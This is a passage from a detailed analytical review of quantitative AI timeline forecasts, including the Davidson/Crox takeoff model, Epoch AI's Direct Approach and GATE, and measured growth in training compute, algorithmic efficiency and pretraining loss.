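The model has no single setting for this, so Crox changed its inputs. Crox made the share of chips going to training grow 2.5-fold a year. For software, Crox kept Davidson's estimate that each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and made research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year so that efficiency would grow about 3-fold (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). These changes moved the model's forecast of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

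Crox describes the new growth as five times faster, which is the ratio of the two annual growth multiples. But the time needed to reach a given level of compute depends on the orders of magnitude gained each year, and by that measure growth is 2.7 times faster (1.08 against 0.40). The model doesn't sustain even that pace, because it caps training at 10% of the world's chips and faster growth reaches the cap sooner. In Crox's final run, effective compute rises by five orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2028, or about sevenfold a year.

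The second step lowered the compute requirement, and the arithmetic is short:

1. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, from the standard formula of six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data.
2. Threefold algorithmic progress a year since 2022 turns this into about 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP.
3. Crox estimated the size of two closed models from their prices, which gave about 5 × 10^26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10^27 for OpenAI's o1. The calculation uses 10^27.
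4. Crox guessed that such systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.
5. Going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude, of which the first two lead from 1% to 20%. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5% lies about 30% of the way from 1% to 20%. Getting that far uses up about 0.6 orders of magnitude and leaves about 5.4.
6. Multiplying 10^27 by 10^5.4 gives 2.5 × 10^32, which Crox puts at about 2 × 10^32.

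| Growth in effective compute | Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| About 12-fold a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

The two changes overlap, since each order of magnitude removed from the requirement saves less time when growth is fast. Crox attributes about half of the total shift to the growth data, which is the most the data could account for. Faster growth saves a little over five years at the old requirement but only about three at the new one, so most of the move to 2028 depends on the guess in step 4.

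### How much depends on the 2.5%

Crox put the true share somewhere between 1% and 10% but admitted that the estimate was hard to ground in data. METR had found in July 2024 that leading models could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes, and on its later research-engineering benchmark, RE-Bench, they matched experts who were given a few hours. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected help with software engineering to drive near-term automation. Crox also thought a researcher might pay $500 a month for AI tools, which is about 1% of a $500,000 salary.

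None of this measures the share of research work, weighted by value, that a company could hand over to AI. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a score, unlike most research. Paying for a tool shows that it is useful but doesn't show that it has replaced any particular part of the job.

The answer is not very sensitive to the guessed share. The table repeats steps 5 and 6 for other shares and converts the difference into time at twelvefold growth, ignoring any speedup from automation.

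| Share automated in 2024 | Compute requirement | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^33 FLOP | 7 months later |
| 2.5% | 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP | – |
| 5% | 8 × 10^31 FLOP | 5 months earlier |
| 10% | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | 10 months earlier |

The bigger assumption is that going from 1% to 100% still takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Under Davidson's original settings, AI automates nothing below 10^30 FLOP, and the best models of 2024 were at about 10^27. Anyone who thinks those models were already automating some research has to change the settings, but not necessarily the requirement for full automation. Crox could have kept that requirement at 10^36 and concluded that the distance is longer, with nine orders of magnitude still to go. At twelvefold annual growth, those nine would take a little over eight years from 2024 and end around 2033, before counting any speedup. Crox's 5.4 take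 five years and end in 2029. The evidence from 2024 is compatible with both readings because it only shows where automation begins.

The 2.5% also refers only to AI research, whereas the requirement is for the whole economy. Davidson's model assumes that research is easier to automate. When AI can do 20% of research tasks in the model, it can do only 6% of tasks in the whole economy. If the same ratio held in 2024, the requirement would be nearly one order of magnitude higher, which would add about nine months.

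### The scenarios that average 2030

Crox's headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios that Crox worked out on spreadsheets, not the output of either run. The scenarios leave out AI's effect on research until about the last year.

| Scenario | Share automated in 2024 | Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | Stays at current rates | 2026 |
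| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Training compute slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Training compute slows to 1.5-fold a year, and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold throughout | 2035 |

Crox attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so their average is not a median or an expected date. The conservative scenario combines a longer climb with an AI winter in which companies spend far less than they have been.

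The aggressive date has almost passed without full automation. In the central scenario, AI can do at least 20% of research tasks by the end of 2026, but progress barely speeds up until 2028, when AI does more than 80% of them. If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic had already doubled by October 2026, the speedup has come earlier than Crox expected. Crox has also agreed that data centres will cost more than the $10 billion the central scenario allowed for training a leading model in 2027.

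### Why Alexander's growth rates differ from Crox's

Alexander's retrospective draws on Crox's review but gives different growth rates. Alexander puts the old rate at 3.6-fold a year and the measured rate at 10.7-fold, while Crox puts them at 2.5-fold and 12-fold. The difference between 10.7 and 12 is trivial and comes from Crox's slightly higher figure for growth in physical compute.

The old rate matters more, and the figure of 3.6 is probably a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's own comparison also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute, so Alexander may have copied it from the wrong place. Cotra's assumptions about chip prices, algorithms and spending together imply about 2.5-fold growth a year, which also supports the lower figure. At that rate, going from 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP would take 30 years from 2020, ending in 2050, close to her median of 2052. At 3.6-fold growth, it would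 end in 2042.

The error in the growth rate was therefore larger than it appears from Alexander's numbers. At the measured rate, the same increase takes 12 years, so the correction shortens the time by about 18 years instead of 10.

Epoch AI's numbers alone bring the date in Davidson's model down to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander says. Getting to 2030 or earlier also takes the lower compute requirement, which came from Crox's guess about automation.

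### Criticism of the gap and Davidson's replies

Davidson ranked the compute requirement as the most important input for the length of takeoff, followed by the effective FLOP gap. A reviewer put the gap first in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*.

The most specific criticism concerns how the code fills in the rest of the curve. It uses only the requirement and the gap, and stretches or squeezes every other level of automation to fit. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the figure for 20% of tasks alone:

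| Share of tasks automated | Davidson's best guess | Hardest tasks made 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 FLOP | 10^39 FLOP |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

The easy tasks have become about ten times easier, although the new belief was not about them. As a result, the jump in investment at 6% automation comes about two and a half years earlier. When a critic rewrote the code to keep the difficulty of the easy tasks unchanged, takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

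Davidson replied that the two halves of the curve are probably correlated, so if tasks are closely bunched above 20%, they should be bunched below it too. That is a reasonable general expectation but a poor rule to build into the code, since someone may have evidence about long, difficult tasks that doesn't bear on easy ones. The code also makes the distance from 1% to 20% half as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, though Davidson wrote in his full report that he expected it to be at least roughly as large.

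Correcting that would move the two forecasts in opposite directions. Davidson fixes the compute requirement for full automation, so a wider range of compute leading up to it means that AI starts helping with research at a lower level of compute, and therefore sooner, which brings full automation forward. Crox instead fixes the position of 2024's models, so a wider range raises the requirement. If the first part of the range covered four orders of magnitude instead of two, Crox's requirement would rise to about 6 × 10^33 FLOP and the date would be about 15 months later.

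Davidson concluded from his version that, for a given requirement, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. The same critic objected that this is true only if nothing else changes. Whatever slows takeoff might also make it harder for AI labour to substitute for human labour, or make companies unwilling to pay for models that think for a long time. Widening the gap to seven orders of magnitude and adding both effects produces a slower takeoff and a later arrival in Davidson's model.

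Kannegieter offered five further arguments for later median dates, and published them at Davidson's encouragement. But a review posted with *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* still called the model, "unfortunately", the best one available. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson said that AI might make AI researchers about five times as productive within 10 to 15 years, possibly sooner. By his formula, that would require automating about 40% to 80% of their tasks.

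Another objection is that the corrected growth rates miss much of what has driven recent progress. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that AI sped up largely because models began to reason at length before answering. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the last. A commenter replied that longer reasoning gave a one-off gain worth about two years, because it soon costs more than hiring people. The objection applies to any forecast that counts only training compute and algorithmic efficiency, including Crox's spreadsheets. It applies less to Davidson's model, which in 2023 already let developers replace some training with longer thinking. Davidson estimated that this was worth about five years, one of the larger adjustments in the model, and Crox's update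 left that estimate unchanged.

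## Epoch AI's estimates: the Direct Approach and the GATE model

Cotra and Davidson both based the compute requirement on comparisons with the brain. In February 2023, Epoch AI proposed basing it on measurements of language models instead. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) objected that Cotra's distribution covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. They also thought it was hard to test, because it made no predictions about the weaker systems that would come before human-level AI. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute a language model needs before an expert can no longer tell its writing from a person's. But Epoch AI took the requirement from Cotra's report when it built GATE two years later.

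### From prediction error to compute

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The Chinchilla study fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so some loss, E, would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are avoidable error and measure how far the model's text differs statistically from human text.

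Now imagine a perfect judge who knows exactly how likely each token is to come from a person and from the model. Every token gives this judge a little evidence, equal on average to the avoidable error. A human judge misses much of that evidence and has to read more. Barnett and Besiroglu call the ratio between the two the slowdown factor. For a judge who wants to be 90% sure, their equations reduce to:

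**tokens a human judge needs ≈ slowdown factor × 1.76 ÷ avoidable error**

Epoch AI gives chess as an example, with moves in place of tokens. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise that the opponent is a program, and nearly every game ends sooner, the program is probably at least as good as a grandmaster. For transformative AI, it chose scientific writing as the task, because AI that could automate science would probably transform the economy. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's staff estimated that the model would have to pass as human for 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (80% range), and gave a median slowdown factor of 53.

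The middle of that range is about 21,000 tokens. With a slowdown factor of 53, a perfect judge would need 400 tokens, so the avoidable error has to fall to about 0.0044. Reaching that level takes roughly 10^35 FLOP under the Chinchilla formula. The table repeats the calculation for the 15th and 85th percentiles of the slowdown factor.

| Slowdown factor | Tokens a perfect judge needs | Compute requirement |
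|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,100 | About 10^39.5 FLOP |
| 53 | 400 | About 10^35 FLOP |
| 290 | 73 | About 10^30 FLOP |

The range is so wide because the avoidable error falls very slowly as compute grows. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so a modest disagreement about how perceptive human judges are leads to a very large disagreement about compute. If we combine the uncertainties in the slowdown factor and the length of text, the middle 80% of the distribution covers about 18 orders of magnitude, which is hardly narrower than Cotra's, even if the scaling law is exactly right.

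The Direct Approach has the advantage that researchers could measure the slowdown factor. Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment in which participants try to tell a model's output from a human's, and researchers compare the participants' performance with a perfect judge's. But Epoch AI had no reliable data from such experiments, so it polled its own staff.

### Is it an upper bound?

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as a soft upper bound. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, explains that this is because imitating an expert is sufficient for competence but not necessary. For example, if nobody can tell whether an expert or an AI wrote a software project, the AI can program, but an AI could also program well in a style that is recognizably not the expert's.

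Epoch AI later made two adjustments to the distribution. The first reduced the probability of very low requirements, because developers had already trained models with about 10^25 FLOP without producing transformative AI. Because the estimate was an upper bound, the second shrank every requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its original size. This alone brings 10^35 down to about 10^32. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, but the exact fraction is a judgement.

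A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post presenting the method, disputed the bound, arguing that the constant E is only the lowest loss that one architecture can reach with one kind of training and need not equal the true unpredictability of human text. This is a serious problem because the method requires such precision. If the fitted E is just 0.005 above the true value, even a model with no avoidable error is easier to distinguish from human text than the target allows, and no amount of compute would fix that for the same architecture. A different architecture might reach the target with much less compute.

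The method also fits current systems less well than those of 2023. Its formula covers only learning to imitate text, but developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems even if its output doesn't sound human. The upper bound is therefore looser and less informative about when transformative AI might arrive.

### The Direct Approach's dates

Epoch AI estimated the date of transformative AI by combining the compute requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, spending and hardware. The median date is now seven years earlier than in the first version.

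| Version | Median for transformative AI | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Release, May 2023 | 2036 | 70% by 2050 |
| Reported in May 2024 | 2033 | 10% by 2025, 79% by 2100 |
| Current page | 2029 | 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 |

The second row comes from *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the method by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios. The page for Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* includes a changelog. In July 2023, Epoch AI made the adjustment for the upper bound and replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with measurements from computer vision. In August it fixed a bug that had occasionally produced extremely low requirements. In October it raised the growth rate of spending to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. In January 2024 it stopped scaling the probabilities to add up to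 100% by the end of the century. The scaling had made every date look more likely than the model implied.

The log ends in March 2024 and contains no explanation for the difference between the median of 2033 reported in one account and the current median of 2029. None of the logged changes came from new evidence about human judges, the most important unknown in the compute requirement. Epoch AI found inconsistencies in the data behind the Chinchilla formula, and according to Convergence Analysis, correcting the formula makes the forecast even earlier.

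Epoch AI warns that the model's output is an extrapolation, not its researchers' all-things-considered forecast. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, would probably have rejected it. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model still implied transformative AI by 2070 when it used the participants' figures for algorithmic progress and investment. When asked directly, the participants put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 below 20%. They therefore disagreed with the model mainly about whether the projected compute would be enough.

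### How GATE works

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025. Like Davidson's model, it lets partial automation pay for further progress, but it covers the whole economy in more detail. The model runs in a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. Together these increase the supply of effective compute.
2. Some of this compute trains more capable AI, which can do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs AI workers on the tasks that AI can already do.
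3. AI workers, people and ordinary capital produce the world's output.
4. Part of the output becomes new investment.

In the GATE model, an imaginary planner makes all the decisions. Each year, the planner chooses how much to invest and how to divide the compute, aiming to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit economic output. At GATE's default settings, total labour input rises about sixfold if AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantities and people move to the other half. Output then rises about threefold if the stock of ordinary capital stays the same. Both figures are within the range Davidson's formula gives for research.

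The link between compute and automation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a flat section at each end. Between the starting point and the requirement:

**share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_start) ÷ (log₁₀ T − log₁₀ C_start)**

Here f₀ is the share already automated, C is effective compute, C_start is the level at which automation begins to rise, and T is the level needed to automate everything. The share stays at f₀ below C_start and is 100% above T.

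By default, the requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP, the largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10% of tasks are already automated. The remaining input, the gap fraction, is the fraction of the distance between that run and the requirement over which automation rises, and it defaults to 0.55.

1. The largest run is 10^25.7 FLOP, so the distance to the requirement is 10.8 orders of magnitude.
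2. Automation rises over the last 55% of this distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude. It therefore starts at about 10^30.6 FLOP.
3. An effective compute of 10^33.5 FLOP is halfway along the rising section. Half of the remaining 90% is 45%, and adding the original 10% gives 55%.

C covers both the training run and the extra compute that GATE lets a model use to think for longer. Developers can use up to 10^5 times more compute when running a model, and every two orders of magnitude of this increase replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The maximum increase replaces 2.5 orders of magnitude, so training runs can be about 300 times smaller.

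| Effective compute, including longer thinking | Training run needed | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30.6 FLOP | 10^28.1 FLOP | 10% |
| 10^32 FLOP | 10^29.5 FLOP | 32% |
| 10^33.5 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP | 55% |
| 10^35 FLOP | 10^32.5 FLOP | 77% |
| 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP | 100% |

At these settings, the largest known training run as of mid-2026 is more than an order of magnitude too small to automate anything beyond the original 10%. Going from 20% to 100% automation takes 5.3 orders of magnitude, compared with four for Davidson's effective FLOP gap.

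### A requirement from 2020 in units from 2025

The GATE paper takes its compute requirement from Cotra's 2020 report rather than from new evidence. It uses 10^36.5 FLOP as a rough central estimate from the report and a range of 10^33 to 10^41 from her distribution, but her median was about 10^35. GATE's milestone is the automation of essentially all tasks, and a stricter milestone might justify a higher figure, but Epoch AI doesn't give this as its reason.

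Cotra's figures and GATE's also use different units. Cotra's assume 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so its compute requirement should be in terms of 2025 algorithms. *GATE* mentions no conversion, and the number appears not to have been converted. The size of the missing correction depends on how fast algorithms improved in those five years.

| Algorithmic progress, 2020 to 2025 | Total gain | Requirement with 2025 algorithms |
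|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year (GATE's own starting rate) | 14-fold | 10^35.3 FLOP |
| 3-fold a year (Epoch AI's later data) | 243-fold | 10^34.1 FLOP |

If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the correction would bring full automation forward by 1 to 2.5 years. Using the Direct Approach's adjusted estimate would make a larger difference. That estimate, about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, is more than four orders of magnitude below GATE's default, although it is for a less demanding milestone.

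In late November 2026, Epoch AI's online documentation still listed the same compute requirement, gap fraction, largest training run and initial share of automation as the paper.

The paper and the documentation do differ on the returns to software research. In GATE's equation for software progress, λ measures how much extra research spending helps and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Epoch AI explains that progress can accelerate explosively when λ ÷ φ stays above 1, and that it slows even as investment rises when the ratio is below 1. Both documents set λ to 0.14 for software. The paper lists φ as 0.32, which puts the ratio below 1, at 0.44. The documentation puts the ratio above 1, at 1.25, which implies a φ of about 0.11.

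The discrepancy seems to come from switching between labour and money. The paper calculates φ from the effect of more researchers, for which λ is 0.4. It then reduces λ to 0.14, because spending more money doesn't buy proportionally more research labour, but leaves φ unchanged.

### Why GATE still reaches an early date

The AI Futures Project reads GATE as giving 2034 at its median parameters, compared with Cotra's 2052 and Davidson's 2043. GATE's compute requirement is higher than either of theirs, so the earlier date must come from other parts of the model. Two of those parts close much of the gap to that requirement before computing grows at all.

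| | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| From the largest run of early 2025 to the requirement | 10.8 |
| Saved by letting models think for longer | 2.5 |
| Saved by pooling the world's AI compute | Up to 2.3 |
| Left for investment, better chips and better software | 6.0 or more |

The third row reflects the planner's control over the world's computing, which no real company has. GATE starts with 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI, 200 times the size of the largest training run, and the planner can move nearly all of it into training. With these savings, reaching the requirement by 2034 takes growth of about two thirds of an order of magnitude a year, slower than the recent trend in Epoch AI's data.

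According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE*, investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. At the default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

This happens even though expanding quickly is expensive. In GATE's formula, doubling the world's stock of chips in one year makes the new chips cost ten times their normal price. The planner pays because it is certain that AI will eventually do every task and that the reward will be enormous. During automation, the economy grows by 6% to 60% a year, which is 2 to 20 times its usual 3%.

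Users can make investment more cautious with two optional settings. One lowers the return that the planner expects from research, because companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. The other makes investors unsure how much AI can automate. For example, they might start with a 50% chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will reach 100%. Once automation passes half of all tasks, the paper's rule raises the chance of stopping at 80% to 60% and the chance of reaching 100% to 40%. These doubts can delay automation, but they are always wrong, because actual automation always reaches the highest level that investors considered possible.

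### Golub's review and the model's limits

The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and recommended publication. He praised its distinction between hardware research, which improves only newly bought chips, and software research, which improves every chip in use. To his knowledge, no earlier economic model had made this distinction. He also approved of how human labour limits both AI's output and its progress in the model.

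Golub's main criticism was that GATE uses a fixed number for how much AI and human work depend on each other, when this is likely to change. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, and later manage or replace them. He thought that allowing for this could significantly change the model's predictions.

He also asked for a clearer justification of the trade-off between training a model and running it. Companies that sell access to AI usually charge the most for their largest models, so it wasn't obvious to him why a larger model should be cheaper to use for a difficult task. The trade-off affects the date because it accounts for the 2.5 orders of magnitude saved by longer thinking. The idea is reasonable, and Davidson had made a similar adjustment, but GATE assumes it works for every task in the economy.

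Epoch AI acknowledges other limits, some of which make the forecast too early:

- **Data.** GATE assumes that developers never run short of training data. This is most doubtful for physical skills, where collecting data is expensive.
- **Physical work.** AI can replace people at every task without needing robots or other equipment.
- **Moving data between chips.** The paper cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. GATE caps the gain from better software at 10^4, so a run worth 10^34 FLOP needs at least 10^30 actual operations, which is within that range.

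Other omissions have the opposite effect. GATE holds technology outside AI constant, so AI scientists never invent better materials or medicines, and economic growth is slower as a result. Epoch AI recommends using the model for general patterns, such as heavy investment long before AI pays for itself, and not for precise dates, so 2034 should carry little weight as a forecast.

### Erdil's case for longer timelines

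Erdil started the GATE project and wrote its first prototype, but he expects full automation later than its default settings imply. His work on GATE is compatible with that forecast because the model assumes that enough compute will automate every task, and he had already questioned in 2023 whether compute was the right thing to measure.

His research also gives reasons for caution within such a model. The limit on moving data would make very large training runs difficult even for a company that could afford them. Developers would then have to rely more on better algorithms, but Erdil and his colleagues found sharply diminishing returns there. In a 2024 study that GATE uses, they examined the chess program Stockfish, for which they had by far the best data. Their results suggest a λ of about 0.4 for research labour, so doubling the labour would speed up progress by only about 32%.

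Whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips depends on the ratio of λ to φ. Erdil and his colleagues estimated ratios from 0.5 to 3 across several kinds of software. At the low end, automated research would gradually slow down, and at the high end it would keep accelerating. GATE's central figure of 1.25 is only slightly above the threshold for sustained acceleration, and it doesn't account for any shortage of computing power for experiments.

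The acceleration at Anthropic fits these diminishing returns. Its staff guessed at a twelvefold speedup in labour, which, with a λ of 0.4, would make software improve 2.7 times as fast. That is within Cotra's estimate. But whether the acceleration will continue depends on how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find, which this measurement can't show because it comes from a single point in time.

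Erdil has nevertheless moved his forecast much earlier since 2023. In the November 2026 debate he gave a median of 2040, only six years later than GATE's date. He also puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at one in five.

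## Measured growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

All these forecasts depend on how fast the compute used in the largest training runs grows and how fast algorithms improve. Researchers broadly agree on the growth in compute, but their estimates of algorithmic improvement range from less than twofold to about sixfold a year. These differences compound. Over four years, the totals differ by a factor of about two if training compute grows 5-fold a year rather than 4.1-fold, and by a factor of 16 if efficiency improves sixfold a year rather than threefold.

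### Training compute

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it. Outsiders who know the size of a model and of its training data can use the formula that Crox applied to Llama 3.1 405B. Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's full speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of full speed that the chips reached. For example, 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of full speed perform about 10^26 FLOP.

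Epoch AI fits trends to a large collection of training compute estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch's 2024 figure of 4.1-fold growth a year for notable models. Epoch's newer figure of fivefold growth a year covers only frontier language models.

The largest training runs may no longer be growing that fast. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest run in Epoch AI's records a year later. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may have trained models that large without revealing enough for anyone to estimate their size. But evidence from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, indicates that a leading model need not be that large. He said most of the company's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. He added that public estimates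 of their training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capabilities.

### Estimating efficiency from loss

Epoch AI's figure of about threefold a year for algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study. Epoch AI collected the loss of 231 language models, along with their dates and training compute. If a model from 2022 matches the loss of one from 2020 with a ninth of the compute, efficiency has risen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. Exact matches are rare, so researchers fit a formula to all the models at once. In simplified form:

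**loss = E + k × (training compute × efficiency gain since the base year)^−γ**

E is the unavoidable loss, and k and γ are constants. The fitted efficiency gain best explains why newer models predict text better than older ones trained with the same compute. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every seven to eight months.

Training compute has grown over time, so a good model from 2023 is usually both newer and larger than a mediocre one from 2018, and the data can't cleanly separate the two causes. Gundlach and colleagues restate the study's result as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. They also cite Whitfill's 2025 objection that correcting for this correlation might reduce the total gain about tenfold, which would lower the annual gain to twofold.

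### Estimating efficiency from benchmark scores

Benchmarks measure what a model can do more directly than loss does, but new models soon get nearly every question right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used this formula:

**expected score = σ(α × (C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so a computer can search for the values that best reproduce all the scores. This puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

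Measuring capability on a common scale lets researchers compare how much compute it took to reach the same level in different years. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, double the earlier figure. Part of the difference probably arises because benchmark scores reflect improvements developers make after pretraining, while a base model's loss does not.

Estimates of progress also depend on the choice of tasks. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Measuring Anthropic's progress on images alone would give a lower figure than measuring it on code.

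Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower rate from their own small experiments. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is close to the 1.7-fold rate in the study of image classifiers that Cotra used in 2020.

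### Gains that depend on scale

Small experiments may give low rates because some improvements save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by changing one component of a small model at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed. These tests accounted for less than a tenfold gain. According to the literature, innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Multiplying the separate gains would also have overstated the total, since improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold gave only a 7.9-fold gain when combined.

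Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its predecessor, the LSTM, needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. The better balance between model size and data that the Chinchilla study recommended adds another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gain the team could reconstruct. But the team's largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating across many orders of magnitude.

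| Estimate | Test of equal performance | Scale of training | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Up to leading models | About 6-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2012 to 2023 | Loss | Small to large | 2.5- to 3-fold |
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | Up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | Loss | Small | Under 1.5-fold |

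The arrival formula adds growth in training compute to growth in efficiency, which assumes that each could continue without the other. That assumption fails if efficiency depends on scale. Some of the measured gain in efficiency came from using existing methods in larger runs, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, a transformer looks more efficient every time developers train a larger one, even if nobody has invented a new method.

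Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects scale to distort measured efficiency gains only slightly if companies compare each model with the previous year's. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could apply the 2026 methods to a run of only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

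The difference matters more for a compute requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms. Over six years, annual gains of 3.3-fold compound to nearly 1,400-fold and gains of 2.5-fold to about 240-fold, a gap of three quarters of an order of magnitude. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed for the second calculation.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that AI companies use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. The post also included OpenAI's own measurements of pretraining progress. OpenAI had tested its base models (models before any reinforcement learning) on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91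 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss record of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

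The acceleration is surprising because steady growth in effective compute should make loss fall more and more slowly. Each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so each removes less than the last. A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that effective compute grew seven times as fast, and converting one to the other requires an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which is hard to measure.

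Under the Chinchilla formula, cutting avoidable loss to a tenth of its value takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The rate may differ for OpenAI's code, but applying this one to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 shows how sensitive the answer is.

| Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss, before and after | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 and 0.56 | 5-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.51 and 0.36 | 10-fold |
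| 0.6 | 0.31 and 0.16 | 70-fold |

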